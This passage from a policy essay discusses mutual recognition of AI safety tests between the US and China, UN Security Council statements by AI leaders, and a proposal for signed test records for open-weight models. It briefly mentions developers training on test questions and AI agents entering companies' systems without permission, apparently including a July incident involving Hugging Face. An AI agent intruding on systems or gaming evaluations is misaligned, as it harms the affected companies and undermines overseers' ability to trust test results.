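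Two countries can share a standard without accepting each other's checks that products meet it. More than 30 countries, including the United States, accept each other's certificates for secure computer products under an arrangement based on a standard called the Common Criteria. China has adopted the same standard nationally but isn't part of the arrangement, so neither country is obliged to accept the other's certificates.

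For AI, both countries' laboratories would first need to get similar results from the same model. They could start by testing one open-weight model and comparing scores, which requires no treaty and no sharing of secrets. Content requirements could go into national annexes, like the extra requirements for the charger. The American certificate would then cover the shared tests, and a Chinese laboratory would test only for content that Beijing prohibits. The certificate would have to name the exact version tested. A buyer can confirm the version of a downloaded model by checking its digital fingerprint, but this is harder when the model runs on the provider's servers.

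Governments also have few test results to recognise. The United States requires no general safety certificate for chatbots, and the leading American chatbots aren't available in mainland China. Recognition would probably be most useful in other markets at first. If Indonesia accepted reports from approved American and Chinese laboratories, the bank in Jakarta from the earlier example could compare an American and a Chinese model on the same terms.

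### What the Security Council heard

At the UN Security Council on 23 September 2026, Anthropic's Dario Amodei proposed starting with narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons. He also called for evaluation methods that keep up with AI, and common global standards for testing whether people could misuse a model or lose control of it, according to dpa-AFX's *OpenAI, Anthropic Chiefs Brief Security Council On AI Concerns* (2026). Roytburg adds that he wanted governments to build ways of verifying each other's commitments, and then a global alert system. The ban would be easy to sign, since the biological weapons treaty already forbids such weapons, but it would be very hard to check, whereas common tests would be easier to check once countries agreed on them, which would be harder to achieve.

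Altman asked for fast, shared incident reporting. He also said that governments accountable to their people should shape the most important decisions, and that labs in San Francisco shouldn't make them alone. He argued that countries that compete and "don't always like each other very much" have cooperated over powerful technologies before, according to The Korea Times' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful* (2026). Yoshua Bengio, an AI scientist who co-chairs a UN scientific panel and co-wrote the paper by Bucknall and colleagues, told the Council that the race was a product of the companies' own choices, according to Yeni Şafak's *OpenAI, Anthropic chiefs warn UN against unilateral AI control*.

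The News International's *DeepSeek to brief UN Security Council on AI risks* (2026) reported the day before the meeting that the UN had also invited DeepSeek and Moonshot. Press accounts of the meeting quote Altman, Amodei and Clément Delangue of Hugging Face but no one from a Chinese company. A public commitment to common tests from DeepSeek would have been more informative than another from Anthropic, because outsiders know less about what Chinese labs would accept.

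Washington rejected any global regulator. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, wanted bodies like the Council to share best practices that help countries build their own expertise (The Indian Express, *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful*). That still leaves room for voluntary technical standards. Fu Cong, China's ambassador, accused "certain major Powers" of seeking digital hegemony and warned that rival blocs would fragment technical standards and make systems incompatible (dpa-AFX, *China Rejects 'quest For Digital Hegemony'; US Dismisses Global AI Governance*). Britain went furthest among the large powers in backing what Amodei wanted. Its foreign secretary, Ed Miliband, spoke of working towards a single set of global principles and standards (Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office, *Foreign Secretary Address to the UNSC on Artificial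 Intelligence*, 2026).

Poorer countries had a different objection. Pakistan warned about "denial of technology" while supporting China's new AI organisation (Geo News' *Pakistan urges human control over AI, warns against technological exclusion* (2026)). Thérèse Kayikwamba Wagner, foreign minister of the Democratic Republic of the Congo, said developing countries shouldn't be "mere recipients" of standards they had little part in shaping. The Straits Times' *At UN, developing nations call for bigger say in shaping AI future* reports that 128 delegations raised AI in that year's General Assembly debate, up from five delegations four years earlier.

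Their fear that a safety standard is a pretext is reasonable. Extensive testing favours rich companies, as Roytburg points out, and the American chip rule applies to Chinese firms even if they behave well. A standard would look much less like a pretext if passing it brought something in return, such as easier access to chips or cloud services, but Washington hasn't offered that. A smaller step would be to publish the tests and let laboratories in Islamabad or Kinshasa qualify to run them. The Common Criteria arrangement lets some countries accept certificates without running their own certification scheme, which suits governments that want safe products but can't afford the laboratories.

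### A first requirement that both sides could check

Open-weight models are the easiest place to begin, because anyone can examine them and both countries produce them. Companies such as Alibaba, Zhipu, Nvidia and Microsoft could agree to publish three signed items with every open-weight release: a fingerprint of each file, a bill of materials in one named format, and a test record with the settings, the model's answers and the score. A buyer could check the signatures and the format in seconds and rerun the test on its own computers.

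A rerun won't match the reported results exactly, because the same model can give slightly different answers on different chips. But if a developer reported a 3 percent failure rate and a rerun of 1,000 prompts found 6 percent, the difference would be very unlikely to be due to chance.

Developers could train their models on the test questions if they knew them. An independent laboratory could write a second set and publish only its fingerprint before the release. After testing the model, it would publish the questions, and anyone could use the fingerprint to confirm that the laboratory hadn't changed them to favour or embarrass a developer. Questions about weapons should stay secret even after testing, so the first version should leave them out.

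The companies would need some penalty for a missing or false record. Amazon and Microsoft already offer Chinese models on their clouds, and each could refuse to list a model whose record is missing or false. The developer would then lose sales without any government having to act. Each cloud company should decide separately, since a joint boycott would raise antitrust problems. Work on the standard should fit within the American export exemption if the standard is public and involves only low-level technology.

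OpenAI and Anthropic mostly sell access to their models, so they couldn't offer buyers the file check. They could give approved laboratories stable test accounts and accept a second requirement, to notify any company whose systems their AI agents enter without permission. That company could check the notice against its own records, as Hugging Face could have done in July. Nobody could easily check for break-ins that neither the developer nor the victim had noticed, or that the developer had noticed and kept to itself.
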